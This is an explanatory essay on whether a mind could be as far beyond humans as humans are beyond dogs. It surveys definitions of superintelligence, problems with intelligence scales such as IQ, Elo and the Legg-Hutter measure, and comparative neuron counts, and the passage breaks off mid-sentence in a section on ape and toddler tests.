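# Could a mind be built that is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs?

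## What the claim says

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence that clearly exceeds the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea entered the academic literature in the 1960s, and by 2025 two AI laboratories, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Safe Superintelligence, had the word in their names. Some forecasts go further and end with a mind as far beyond the ablest humans as humans are beyond dogs, referred to here as a species-jump superintelligence. This is a stronger claim, because a system could beat every living person at every task by a modest margin and still fall far short of that gap.

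A dog that lives in a mortgaged house knows the rooms, the people who belong there and the sound of the car. It cannot understand that a bank lent money for the house, or that it and the family will have to leave if the payments stop. It may learn that a certain car ride ends at the vet's, but not that the injection there prepares its body to fight a disease it has never had. Neither a better teacher nor the company of a hundred other dogs would help it understand these things.

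If such a mind existed, humans would be in the position that dogs are in now. They would notice regularities in what the mind did, and would come to welcome some of its acts and dread others. They would not understand its reasons, even if it explained them patiently, because the explanation would use ideas that no human can form. Philosophers dispute whether there are any such ideas. People might not even notice that they were missing something, just as a dog does not notice that it has no concept of a mortgage.

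A mind could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs without being better at everything. Dogs follow scents that no human can smell, and the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans cannot learn to speak animal "languages". There is also no agreed unit for the distance from dog to human, so "as far" is for now a comparison rather than a quantity.

### Four levels of "smarter than humans"

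People use "smarter than humans" to mean at least four different things. Designing a new drug shows how much they differ.

1. Better than humans at one task. A program predicts the shape into which a protein folds, which helps chemists see where a drug molecule could attach. People still choose the disease, make the molecule and run the trials. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for protein structures, belongs here.

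2. Better than the best human at nearly every task. One system outdoes the best medicinal chemist at chemistry, the best toxicologist at foreseeing side effects and the best statistician at planning the trial. A large drug company might still get more done, because it has thousands of people working at once and they catch one another's mistakes.

3. Better than large organizations of experts. The system now beats the whole company, and would beat it even if the company's staff worked together perfectly. Its drugs are better and they come sooner. A pharmacologist who sat down with the records could follow, with enough time, why each of them works.

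4. A species jump. The patients recover, and the ablest pharmacologists cannot work out why. More time would not help them, since they lack the ideas in which the explanation runs. They might even be wrong to think of the thing as a drug, much as a dog that knows the needle has not thereby understood what a vaccine is.

Doing something no human can do is not enough for the last of these. Yampolskiy lists narrow programs that already did such things in 2020, including one that predicted a person's age, gender and smoking status from an image of the retina. No doctor can do that by eye, but they all understand the task and what would count as a correct answer.

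A better test is whether greater numbers could make up the difference. No number of dogs, working for any length of time, would develop a vaccine. If the same is true of humans and a mind as far beyond them as they are beyond dogs, there are tasks on which no number of human experts could match that mind, and on those tasks it would beat any organization. But a system that beat every organization on Earth would not necessarily be such a mind, because it could do so by doing recognizably human work faster and with fewer errors.

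### The main definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Chalmers quotes the definition in full in *The Singularity* (2010). It compares the machine with the cleverest person but doesn't specify how large the gap must be. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. If he was right, a machine as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs might appear somewhere in that sequence, though the first ultraintelligent machine need not be that far ahead.

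Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, emphasized breadth. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", though "greatly" is as imprecise as Good's "far". He distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster or better at the things humans already do.

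Of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom described, only quality superintelligence resembles a jump between species, and he explained it by the difference between other animals and humans. The definition does not specify how large the difference in quality has to be. Speed alone would not be enough, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not arrive at the idea of a loan. The collective form is harder to judge. A larger pack of ordinary dogs would get no closer to that idea, but a group of minds that shared enough of their thinking might amount to one better mind. Bostrom held that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually bring about the others. For instance, a very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

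Chalmers builds the gap between species into his definition. He uses three grades. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any margin. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a larger gap than the one in the dog comparison if a mouse ranks below a dog. Chalmers also does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, so a system that was superintelligent only in Bostrom's speed sense might not reach even AI+. The mouse is an illustration (Chalmers introduces it with "say"), and he assumes for the sake of argument that some measure could place mice, people and machines on one scale. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*,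 adopts AI++ as the meaning of superintelligence and adds that it would need a rigorously defined scale.

The most concrete bar comes from Google DeepMind, where Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define both human-level AI and what lies above it. Their AGI, or artificial general intelligence, performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI, or artificial superintelligence, exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity, a condition that excludes AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as masters of a single domain. They then give the bar a size:

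- The opponent is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of experts, well coordinated, all working on a single problem.
- The group has ten years, and the technology and accumulated culture of 2010.
- The system must reliably do better than the group, and must take less time by a factor of ten or so, which means about one year.

The 2010 cut-off is needed because people with better tools can do more. Without it, a group of humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the problem.

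For the drug company, this would mean a system that achieves more in a year than a staff the size of a large corporation could in a decade. That is an enormous advantage, but it is not a gap like the one between dogs and humans. The standard is close to the most that humans can do together, and a system could meet it with ideas that any competent chemist could follow. The system could also be a collective itself, since Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies of a system running in parallel.

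They mention but set aside a stricter criterion, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping. This comes closer to the dog's position, since a dog can't help a team of chemists with their work. But it still differs, because people can understand work they can't help with. For example, a person adds nothing to a pocket calculator's long division but understands division perfectly well.

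People use the same label for different levels of ability, so the label alone is a poor guide to what they are claiming. Yampolskiy uses "AGI" for a system that can learn anything that any agent could learn. By that definition, humans are not general intelligences, and AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as capable as a median person.

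### Models, architectures and existence proofs

Today's chatbots run on trained models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers start out more or less random. A training procedure then runs the model on a vast number of examples, adjusting the numbers a little each time to improve the output.

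An architecture is the underlying design of a system, including its parts, how they work together and how the system learns. The same architecture can produce weak or strong models, depending on the data and computing power used in training. Genewein and colleagues stress the difference between an architecture and a model when they compare real systems with an ideal learner from mathematical theory. They write that it is fair to compare the ideal learner with an architecture and its training method, but not with a model that has already been trained.

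One of today's architectures might produce a species-jump mind if it were trained enough, in which case the design already exists and only the trained model is missing. Or no amount of training may be enough, and somebody would have to invent a different design. Nobody has a design that is known to produce such a mind, and we can't tell which possibility is true just from the fact that no such mind exists.

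An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an actual example of it. Birds were an existence proof of heavier-than-air flight long before anyone built an aeroplane, and the human brain is one for human-level intelligence. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced minds like ours without foresight, such minds are attainable, and designers who can look ahead should be able to produce them faster. He grants that an opponent could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

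Even a sound proof that something can exist doesn't show how to build it. Engineers could see from birds that flight was possible, but they still had to work out how to build an engine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He gives the example of human reproduction, which produces human-level minds every day but, as things stand, is not obviously extendible.

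There is no known example of a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. The existence of humans proves that a mind can be that far beyond a dog's, but not that one can be equally far beyond a human's.

### Possible, buildable, soon

An exact definition of a species-jump mind does not settle whether one could exist under the laws of physics. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI, which by definition achieves the best possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. It is as far above any human as the mathematics allows, but it is incomputable, so no computer could ever run it and real systems can only approximate it. Whether those approximations could rise far enough above humans is a separate question.

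Even if such a mind is possible, people might not be able to build it, or to build machines that would build it, as Good expected. Chalmers separates these two issues when he lists the ways his argument might fail. One possibility is that humans are already at the limit of possible intelligence. Another is that much greater intelligence is possible, but humans can't create anything above their own level. He finds neither idea very plausible, though he thinks both deserve a mention. He also distinguishes having the capacity to build something from using it, since a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could stop a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

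A third question is when this would happen. Chalmers includes the timing in his argument as an explicit qualifier, which a reader can remove. He says human-level AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step "soon after", meaning within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he guessed that the chance of it before 2100 was somewhere over one-half. Genewein and colleagues study the route from AGI to ASI without committing to a date for AGI.

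A dated forecast includes all three claims, because a mind built by 2035 must be physically possible and within someone's ability to build. An argument that such a mind is physically possible supports only the first claim, so it doesn't favor a forecast for the next decade over one for the next millennium. Two dated forecasts have already failed. Chalmers records that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected the intelligence explosion by 2021. The writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Neither period has ended. The missed dates count against the reasoning that produced them, which in Yudkowsky's case was an extrapolation of computer speeds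 that he later disowned. They are weak evidence on whether anyone could ever build such a mind, and they have almost no bearing on whether physics allows it.

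## Whether the distance between minds can be measured

Saying that a mind could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs makes sense only if all three can be placed on a scale where the distances between them can be compared. Chalmers assumed such a scale for the sake of argument. Researchers have proposed several, and estimates of how far away such a mind would be depend heavily on which one is used.

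### Ranks and distances

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, because each scratches the one before. These numbers are evenly spaced, but direct laboratory measurements of hardness show that the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the step from topaz to corundum. On a cardinal scale, the size of the gaps also has meaning. In Celsius, for example, it takes about as much heat to warm a litre of water from 10 to 20 degrees as from 20 to 30.

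One way to test which kind of scale a claim needs is to stretch the numbers while keeping their order. Suppose a dog scores 1, a human 10 and some other mind 19, so the two gaps are equal. Squaring the scores keeps the order but changes the gaps to 99 and 261. "Humans are smarter than dogs" stays true however the scores are stretched in this way, but the claim that the other mind is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs is true only on the original scores.

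IQ scores are based on ranks, though they look like measured amounts. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, ranks them, and assigns scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100. Somebody who does better than about 98% of the sample gets 130, and somebody who does better than about 99.9% gets 145. The gaps from 115 to 130 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because the publisher chose that curve, not because anyone has measured equal differences in intelligence. A dog would rank below every human, but that rank wouldn't show how far below, so IQ can't measure the distance between dogs and humans. A publisher could design a separate test for dogs and set their average at 100, but those scores couldn't be compared with human scores.

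### A score over every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that doesn't depend on any population. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which the formula describes only by its behaviour. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and yields the next action. A program fits this description, and so does a person pressing buttons.
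- μ is an environment, meaning anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer. Legg and Hutter call that computer the reference machine.
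- Υ, the sum, is the agent's score.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. A player who always guesses one does just as well in the fair game, so it takes more than one environment to tell the two players apart.

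There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests already do. A sensible person continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

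The score applies to dogs, people and machines alike, and differences in it are meaningful. It also has a maximum, which the ideal agent AIXI reaches by definition. If a dog scores d, the ablest human h and AIXI m, a mind as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the dog would score h + (h − d). That is possible only if h − d is no larger than m − h, meaning that the human is no more than halfway from the dog to the maximum.

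Nobody can calculate this sum, because K is incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so none can confirm in every case that it has found the shortest program that works. Researchers can approximate the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts this, and describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

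Even a perfect calculation might give almost no weight to the tasks that most impress us about humans. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Developing a vaccine surely takes more than that to specify, so tasks like it would add next to nothing to humans' lead over dogs.

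The reference machine causes a worse problem. A program that is short in one computer language may be long in another, so K depends on which machine is chosen. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the two complexities can differ only by a constant. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it need not be harmless here. They take any behaviour that a computer could carry out and construct an environment that responds normally until the agent departs from that behaviour, after which the rewards stop for good. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it carries nearly all the weight. The original behaviour then scores close to the maximum, and a similar method can make AIXI score close to the minimum.

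If a computer could imitate a dog, some reference machine would rank the dog above any human who soon did something a dog wouldn't do. Such a machine is contrived, but it is hard to find a principled rule that excludes it. One idea is to accept only machines that are easy to simulate on a natural one, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody must then choose the natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested taking the machine with the fewest internal states, a proposal that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats. That would fix the scores by convention, and a different convention could change the sizes of the gaps between them.

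Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that their use of the score is "not literal". It guides their picture of a continuum from human-level AI up to AIXI. Their test for superintelligence is a contest with tens of thousands of experts, which doesn't require measuring the distance between minds.

### Elo ratings and playing strength

Chess has a working scale. The Elo rating system gives each player a number R and predicts the player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

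expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

Under the Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings can each expect to score one half. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. A 400-point gap means the same odds anywhere on the scale, so Elo seems to be the kind of cardinal measure that the dog comparison needs.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why Elo ratings don't settle the matter. Elo is the logarithm of another measure, called strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Leaving aside an arbitrary constant, strength is 10^(Elo/400). If a program gained 400 points every decade, its Elo would grow linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, by a factor of ten every decade. Both descriptions fit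 the same games, and Ord thinks it is unclear which is better. He adds that the same problem arises for intelligence in general. People could agree completely on how to rank AI systems by intelligence and still have no agreed way to put numbers on the ranking, so progress could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

### A definition built on a gap

At least one prominent definition of superintelligence depends on the choice of scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, requires a superintelligence to outperform the best humans on nearly every cognitive task by twice the gap between those humans and the median professional. The original wording is "2x greater", which read strictly could mean three times as large, but the formula in the notes specifies twice.

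Suppose, purely for illustration, that the median professional chess player has a rating of 2,000 and the best human a rating of 2,800.

| Scale | Median professional | Best human | Twice the gap | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2,000 | 2,800 | 1,600 | 4,400 |
| Playing strength | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 19,800,000 | 29,800,000 (about 2,990 Elo) |

A player rated 4,400 would lose about one point in ten thousand games against the human champion. A player rated 2,990 would score about 75% against the champion, a clear lead that a strong human might still hope to close. A program rated 3,500 would be superintelligent at chess by one calculation and fall far short by the other, even though both calculations use the same wording and the same players.

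The two scales give absurdly different answers when one of the players is a dog. A dog never wins, so its strength is zero. A mind as far above the champion in strength as the champion is above the dog would have twice the champion's strength, or 20 million, which is about 2,920 Elo. It would score two points for every one the champion scored. But Elo is based on the logarithm of strength, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The champion is therefore infinitely far above the dog in Elo, and no mind with a finite rating could be that far above the champion.

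The AI Futures Project uses neither of these scales. Its notes describe a procedure based on rank, which they set out for AI researchers and then apply to superintelligence in general:

1. Imagine drawing endlessly many people from the process that produced the relevant human population, for instance by sampling parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile among them.
3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve.
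4. Require the AI's lead over the top human, in standard deviations, to be twice the top human's lead over the median.

The project also redefines the median professional as the person who would be at the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained professionally for the task. Otherwise the threshold would depend on how many people happen to work in a field and how good they are.

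If the top human is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the threshold is at 9.3. On a bell curve, that is roughly one person in a hundred billion billion, far more people than have ever lived. So the definition amounts to a claim about what a human that rare could do, and the estimate of rarity depends on the bell curve holding in a range where nobody has any data.

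The procedure also fails for a true species jump. Presumably no dog from any number of parallel Earths would ever develop a vaccine. A human vaccine researcher is therefore at exactly the 100th percentile among dogs, which the bell curve places at infinity. A mind that could do what no possible human could do would likewise be infinitely far above us on this scale, whether it exceeded the limit of human ability slightly or vastly. Other scales based on rank have the same limit. The highest of Google DeepMind's five levels of AGI from 2023, as summarised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is "outperforming 100% of skilled humans", with no measure of the margin.

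### Scales for today's AI systems

METR's widely used measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It is measured in units of time, and in theory it can grow without limit. The AI Futures Project argues that it eventually must, since an AI that outperformed humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. Ord compares the measure with the mean time between failures, which engineers use for machines. When a machine stops failing altogether, that figure goes to infinity, but the share of jobs it completes correctly only reaches 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon might still be poor at learning as it goes along or at creative work, and another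 system might solve far harder problems with far less computing power. A time horizon that rises to infinity therefore needn't lead to a mind beyond ours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, tries to measure a wider range of ability by combining many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Any single benchmark has a limited range, because weak systems all score near zero on a hard one and strong systems all score near 100% on an easy one. The index avoids this by estimating an ability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It can then compare systems that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues consider this method, known as benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolation.

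The index is useful for comparing AI systems with one another. But its zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for Elo, so someone could stretch the scale and get a different curve from the same test results. Dogs also can't take the tests, so the index can't measure the distance from dog to human that a species jump would have to match.

### More than one dimension

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, denies that there is a single scale of intelligence on which to measure the distance between minds. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a horse, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order.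 A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet it is dim in other ways. Species can't be ranked by how evolved they are either, since every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors. Kelly expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, some of them better than ours in many respects, but none that is better than ours at everything we do.

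He is right that nobody has a formula for weighing acorn memory against arithmetic, but not every comparison needs one. A mind that is better than another on every dimension that matters ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted. Two minds that each lead on some dimensions may have no definite ranking, and this may well be true of the horse and the octopus, but that doesn't mean no two minds can be ranked.

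Dogs are an awkward case for this reply because they have a better sense of smell than humans. Even if smell itself is a sense and not a kind of thinking, telling an old trail from a fresh one takes more than sensing, and the squirrel's memory is certainly cognitive. So humans don't beat other animals on every dimension, and the reply depends on what "matters" means.

A better defence compares what each side can do about its weaknesses. People can train a dog to follow a scent for them, or draw a map if they can't remember where they buried several thousand things. They understand what the animal achieves well enough to get the same result in another way. A dog can benefit from a vaccine, but it can't set out to get one because it doesn't know vaccines exist. In this sense, humans are still ahead of dogs despite having a worse sense of smell.

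This also limits what Kelly's prediction would prove, because a mind could be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs without being better than us at everything. Kelly argues that designers must trade one ability off against another, which counts against a mind that is best at everything. Humans are also the result of such trade-offs, and we are still far beyond dogs.

### Learning instead of skill

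The AI researcher François Chollet, as Ord reports his view, defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so he would have the scale measure capability per unit of input. Inputs can include training data, computing power and built-in knowledge. If one player reaches a certain level of chess after a hundred games and another reaches it after a million, they are equally good at chess, but the first is much more intelligent. An AI system could outperform every human at every task and still be less intelligent than a child if it had needed enough practice. On this view, evidence that a system is highly skilled would not by itself show that it was a species jump.

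Learning speed can be compared across species. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a 1960s study of the oddity problem, in which the learner must pick out the object that differs from the rest. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to master it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The commenter concludes that the gap between the best and the worst humans is about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys.

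That is true by subtraction, which gives gaps of 622 and 710 trials. By division, the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. A mind as far beyond the best humans as they are beyond monkeys would need about 13 trials by division, but about minus 1,200 by subtraction, which is impossible. This is one old study of one task, and the best humans presumably came to it with much more general knowledge than the monkeys, which counts as an input in Chollet's measure. But even with clean data on a single task, the meaning of "as far" would depend on whether we subtract or divide.

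### A list instead of a number

We can compare humans and dogs without using numbers by listing the tasks that humans can do but no number of dogs could ever learn, such as developing a vaccine. A mind that far beyond humans would have a similar list of tasks that no human or group of humans could learn. This comparison doesn't require a unit of intelligence or weights for different abilities, and stretching a scale doesn't affect it. It also allows for exceptions, since dogs have a better sense of smell than humans, and humans might likewise do a few things that the other mind couldn't.

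The word "learn" is essential. Most people can't read Sanskrit or fly a helicopter, but they could learn to. A list of everything a mind does that humans currently don't would be full of such skills, and would make any unfamiliar skill look like a difference between species. Defining the gap by what humans can't learn also includes part of Chollet's point, because it covers what a mind could come to do as well as what it already does.

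There is no scale for the distance between minds, and a list of things one mind can do and another can't doesn't fully replace one. Counting the entries wouldn't measure the gap, since anyone can split a task like arithmetic into as many smaller tasks as they please. The list of things humans can do and dogs can't is impressive because it includes medicine, writing, law and planning for people not yet born. Whether another mind's list of advantages over humans was equally impressive would be a matter of judgment, and humans might not be able to judge, because they might be unable even to describe some of the entries.

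Humans could still recognise some of a greater mind's abilities by their results, such as a cure that works. It is much harder to show that humans could never have learned to produce those results themselves. Repeated failure is only weak evidence for that, since people failed to cure infections for thousands of years before they discovered antibiotics. We can be more confident that dogs could never learn to make a vaccine, because we understand what making one requires and can see which parts are beyond them.

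## What separates humans from dogs and apes

The gap between humans and other animals is the only one of its kind that anyone has observed. If more of whatever produced it would produce another such gap, it is reasonable to expect a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. But if it came from a change that can happen only once, the comparison with dogs is little evidence of what could exist above us.

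Researchers offer three main explanations. The first is that humans differ from other animals only in degree. On this view, a human brain is an ape's brain with more neurons, and more neurons make an animal more intelligent. Another large increase in neurons should then bring another jump in intelligence, although each jump might require a larger increase than the last.

A different explanation is that our ancestors crossed a threshold, usually thought to be language or the ability to combine symbols into new ideas without limit. People past the threshold can think of a loan and go on to invent insurance and bankruptcy law, while an animal below it never arrives at the idea of a loan. A more powerful mind would be on the same side of the threshold as we are, so there may be no second jump. The physicist David Deutsch holds a strong version of this view, in which any mind past the threshold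 can understand any explanation.

The remaining explanation is culture. A person who grew up alone would be hardly more capable than an ape, and people can make vaccines only because thousands of generations passed on what they learned. If culture explains the gap, a machine should be compared with a civilization rather than a person. A machine cleverer than any individual could still fall far short of what eight billion people can do with their recorded knowledge. To get as far ahead of us as we are of dogs, machines would have to build up knowledge much faster than humanity does, perhaps as a large group of systems that share what they learn.

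### Counting neurons

If the difference is one of degree, it should show up in the brain, most likely in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that mammals use for planning and reasoning. To count the neurons in the cortex, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues break the tissue down in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, then stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They dye the nuclei and count them in a few tiny samples under a microscope. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons shows what share came from neurons, and they scale up from the samples to get the total number of neurons.

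Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, applied this method to eight species of carnivore, including two dogs. A golden retriever had about 625 million neurons in its cortex and a small mixed-breed dog had 429 million, for an average of 528 million. The size of the brain was a poor guide. The retriever had more cortical neurons than a lion, and a brown bear had only about as many as a cat, in a cortex roughly nine times as heavy. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give figures for other mammals:

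| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Compared with a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.53 billion | 1 |
| Rhesus monkey | 1.7 billion | 3 |
| Baboon | 2.9 billion | 5 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 11 |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion | 11–13 |
| Gorilla and orangutan (estimates) | 8–9 billion | 15–17 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 31 |

Humans have about 31 times as many cortical neurons as dogs. This figure is rough because it rests on two dogs and an uncertain human count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with human averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, which would put the ratio anywhere from 19 to 40. The usual figure for the whole human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

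As on other scales, the size of an equivalent jump beyond humans depends on whether we use the ratio between humans and dogs or the difference. A brain with 31 times as many cortical neurons as a human's, which is the ratio between humans and dogs, would have about 500 billion. It would weigh about 37 kilograms by the formula that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues use for primates. Adding the difference between humans and dogs to the human count gives only 32 billion.

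Apart from its size, the human brain looks ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it follows the same rules as other primate brains and has the mass expected for its number of neurons. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, but the same layers, with the same cell types in the same proportions. A small change in growth may be enough to explain the increase. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes laboratory-grown brain tissue in which one stage of division in the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue.

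These findings fit the view that humans differ from apes in degree, but the neuron counts match the animals' abilities poorly. A chimpanzee has about 12 times as many cortical neurons as a dog, while a human has about two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee. If ability followed these ratios, chimpanzees would be most of the way from dogs to humans. Yet no number of chimpanzees would develop a vaccine either. So either the 2.5-fold increase from chimpanzees to humans adds far more ability than the 12-fold increase from dogs to chimpanzees, or something other than neuron count separates humans from apes.

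### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so brain size alone is a poor explanation of intelligence. For elephants, the location of their neurons accounts for the discrepancy fairly well. An elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has three times as many neurons, 257 billion, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the cortex at 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number and somewhat fewer than a chimpanzee's. It tentatively links this cortical count to abilities that elephants share with great apes, such as cooperating and recognizing themselves in a mirror.

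The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, looked like a much better counterexample. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied the brains of ten animals from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted the neurons inside small, randomly placed frames on thin sections, then scaled the count up to the whole neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. The average was 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human figure from similar earlier studies. They concluded that neuron count can't explain why humans outthink whales.

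Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think that counts of this kind are far too high in whales. An earlier study had estimated that minke whales have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino‐de‐Souza's team dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain, including 148 pieces of cortex, doubled the count, and got 3.2 billion. They think the earlier study used too few counting frames, which were so small that they held less than one neuron on average, and sampled too few places in a cortex where neuron density varies. They predict about 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species that Mortensen and colleagues examined.

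The lower figures are more believable. They fit the pattern in hoofed mammals, the whales' nearest relatives on land, and the soup method has agreed with careful counting in sections when researchers tried both on the same tissue. But the recount used a single animal, and the figure for pilot whales is a prediction. Mortensen and colleagues put their sampling error at about 8%, which is too small to explain a twelvefold disagreement. Herculano-Houzel, an author of the recount, is also the leading advocate of the idea that cortical neurons determine cognitive ability, and a count of 37 billion in pilot whales would be strong evidence against that idea, so a count from another laboratory would carry more weight.

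Individual neurons may also do more in some species than in others. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues mention that neurons in the minke whale's cortex have fewer branches and connection points than those in the giraffe's, though the giraffe's brain is much smaller. The 2026 review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* goes further, denying that large-brained primates are "uniformly 'more intelligent'" than other mammals.

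### Apes, toddlers and dogs on the same tests

Tests of behaviour can show which abilities separate the species. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children, who were too young for reading and school, on the same set of tests. There were about 100 chimpanzees, 30 orangutans and 100 children, according to HealthDay's *Toddler study proves humans outsmart apes*. The physical tests covered space, quantities and cause and effect, and included keeping track of which cup held a reward as the experimenter moved the cups. The social tests covered communication, imitation and understanding what someone is trying to do. In one social test, described in Live Science's *Toddlers vs. Apes*, a researcher showed how to pop open a plastic tube with a toy or food inside. The children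 copied the researcher, while the apes tried to break the tube or pull the contents out with their teeth.

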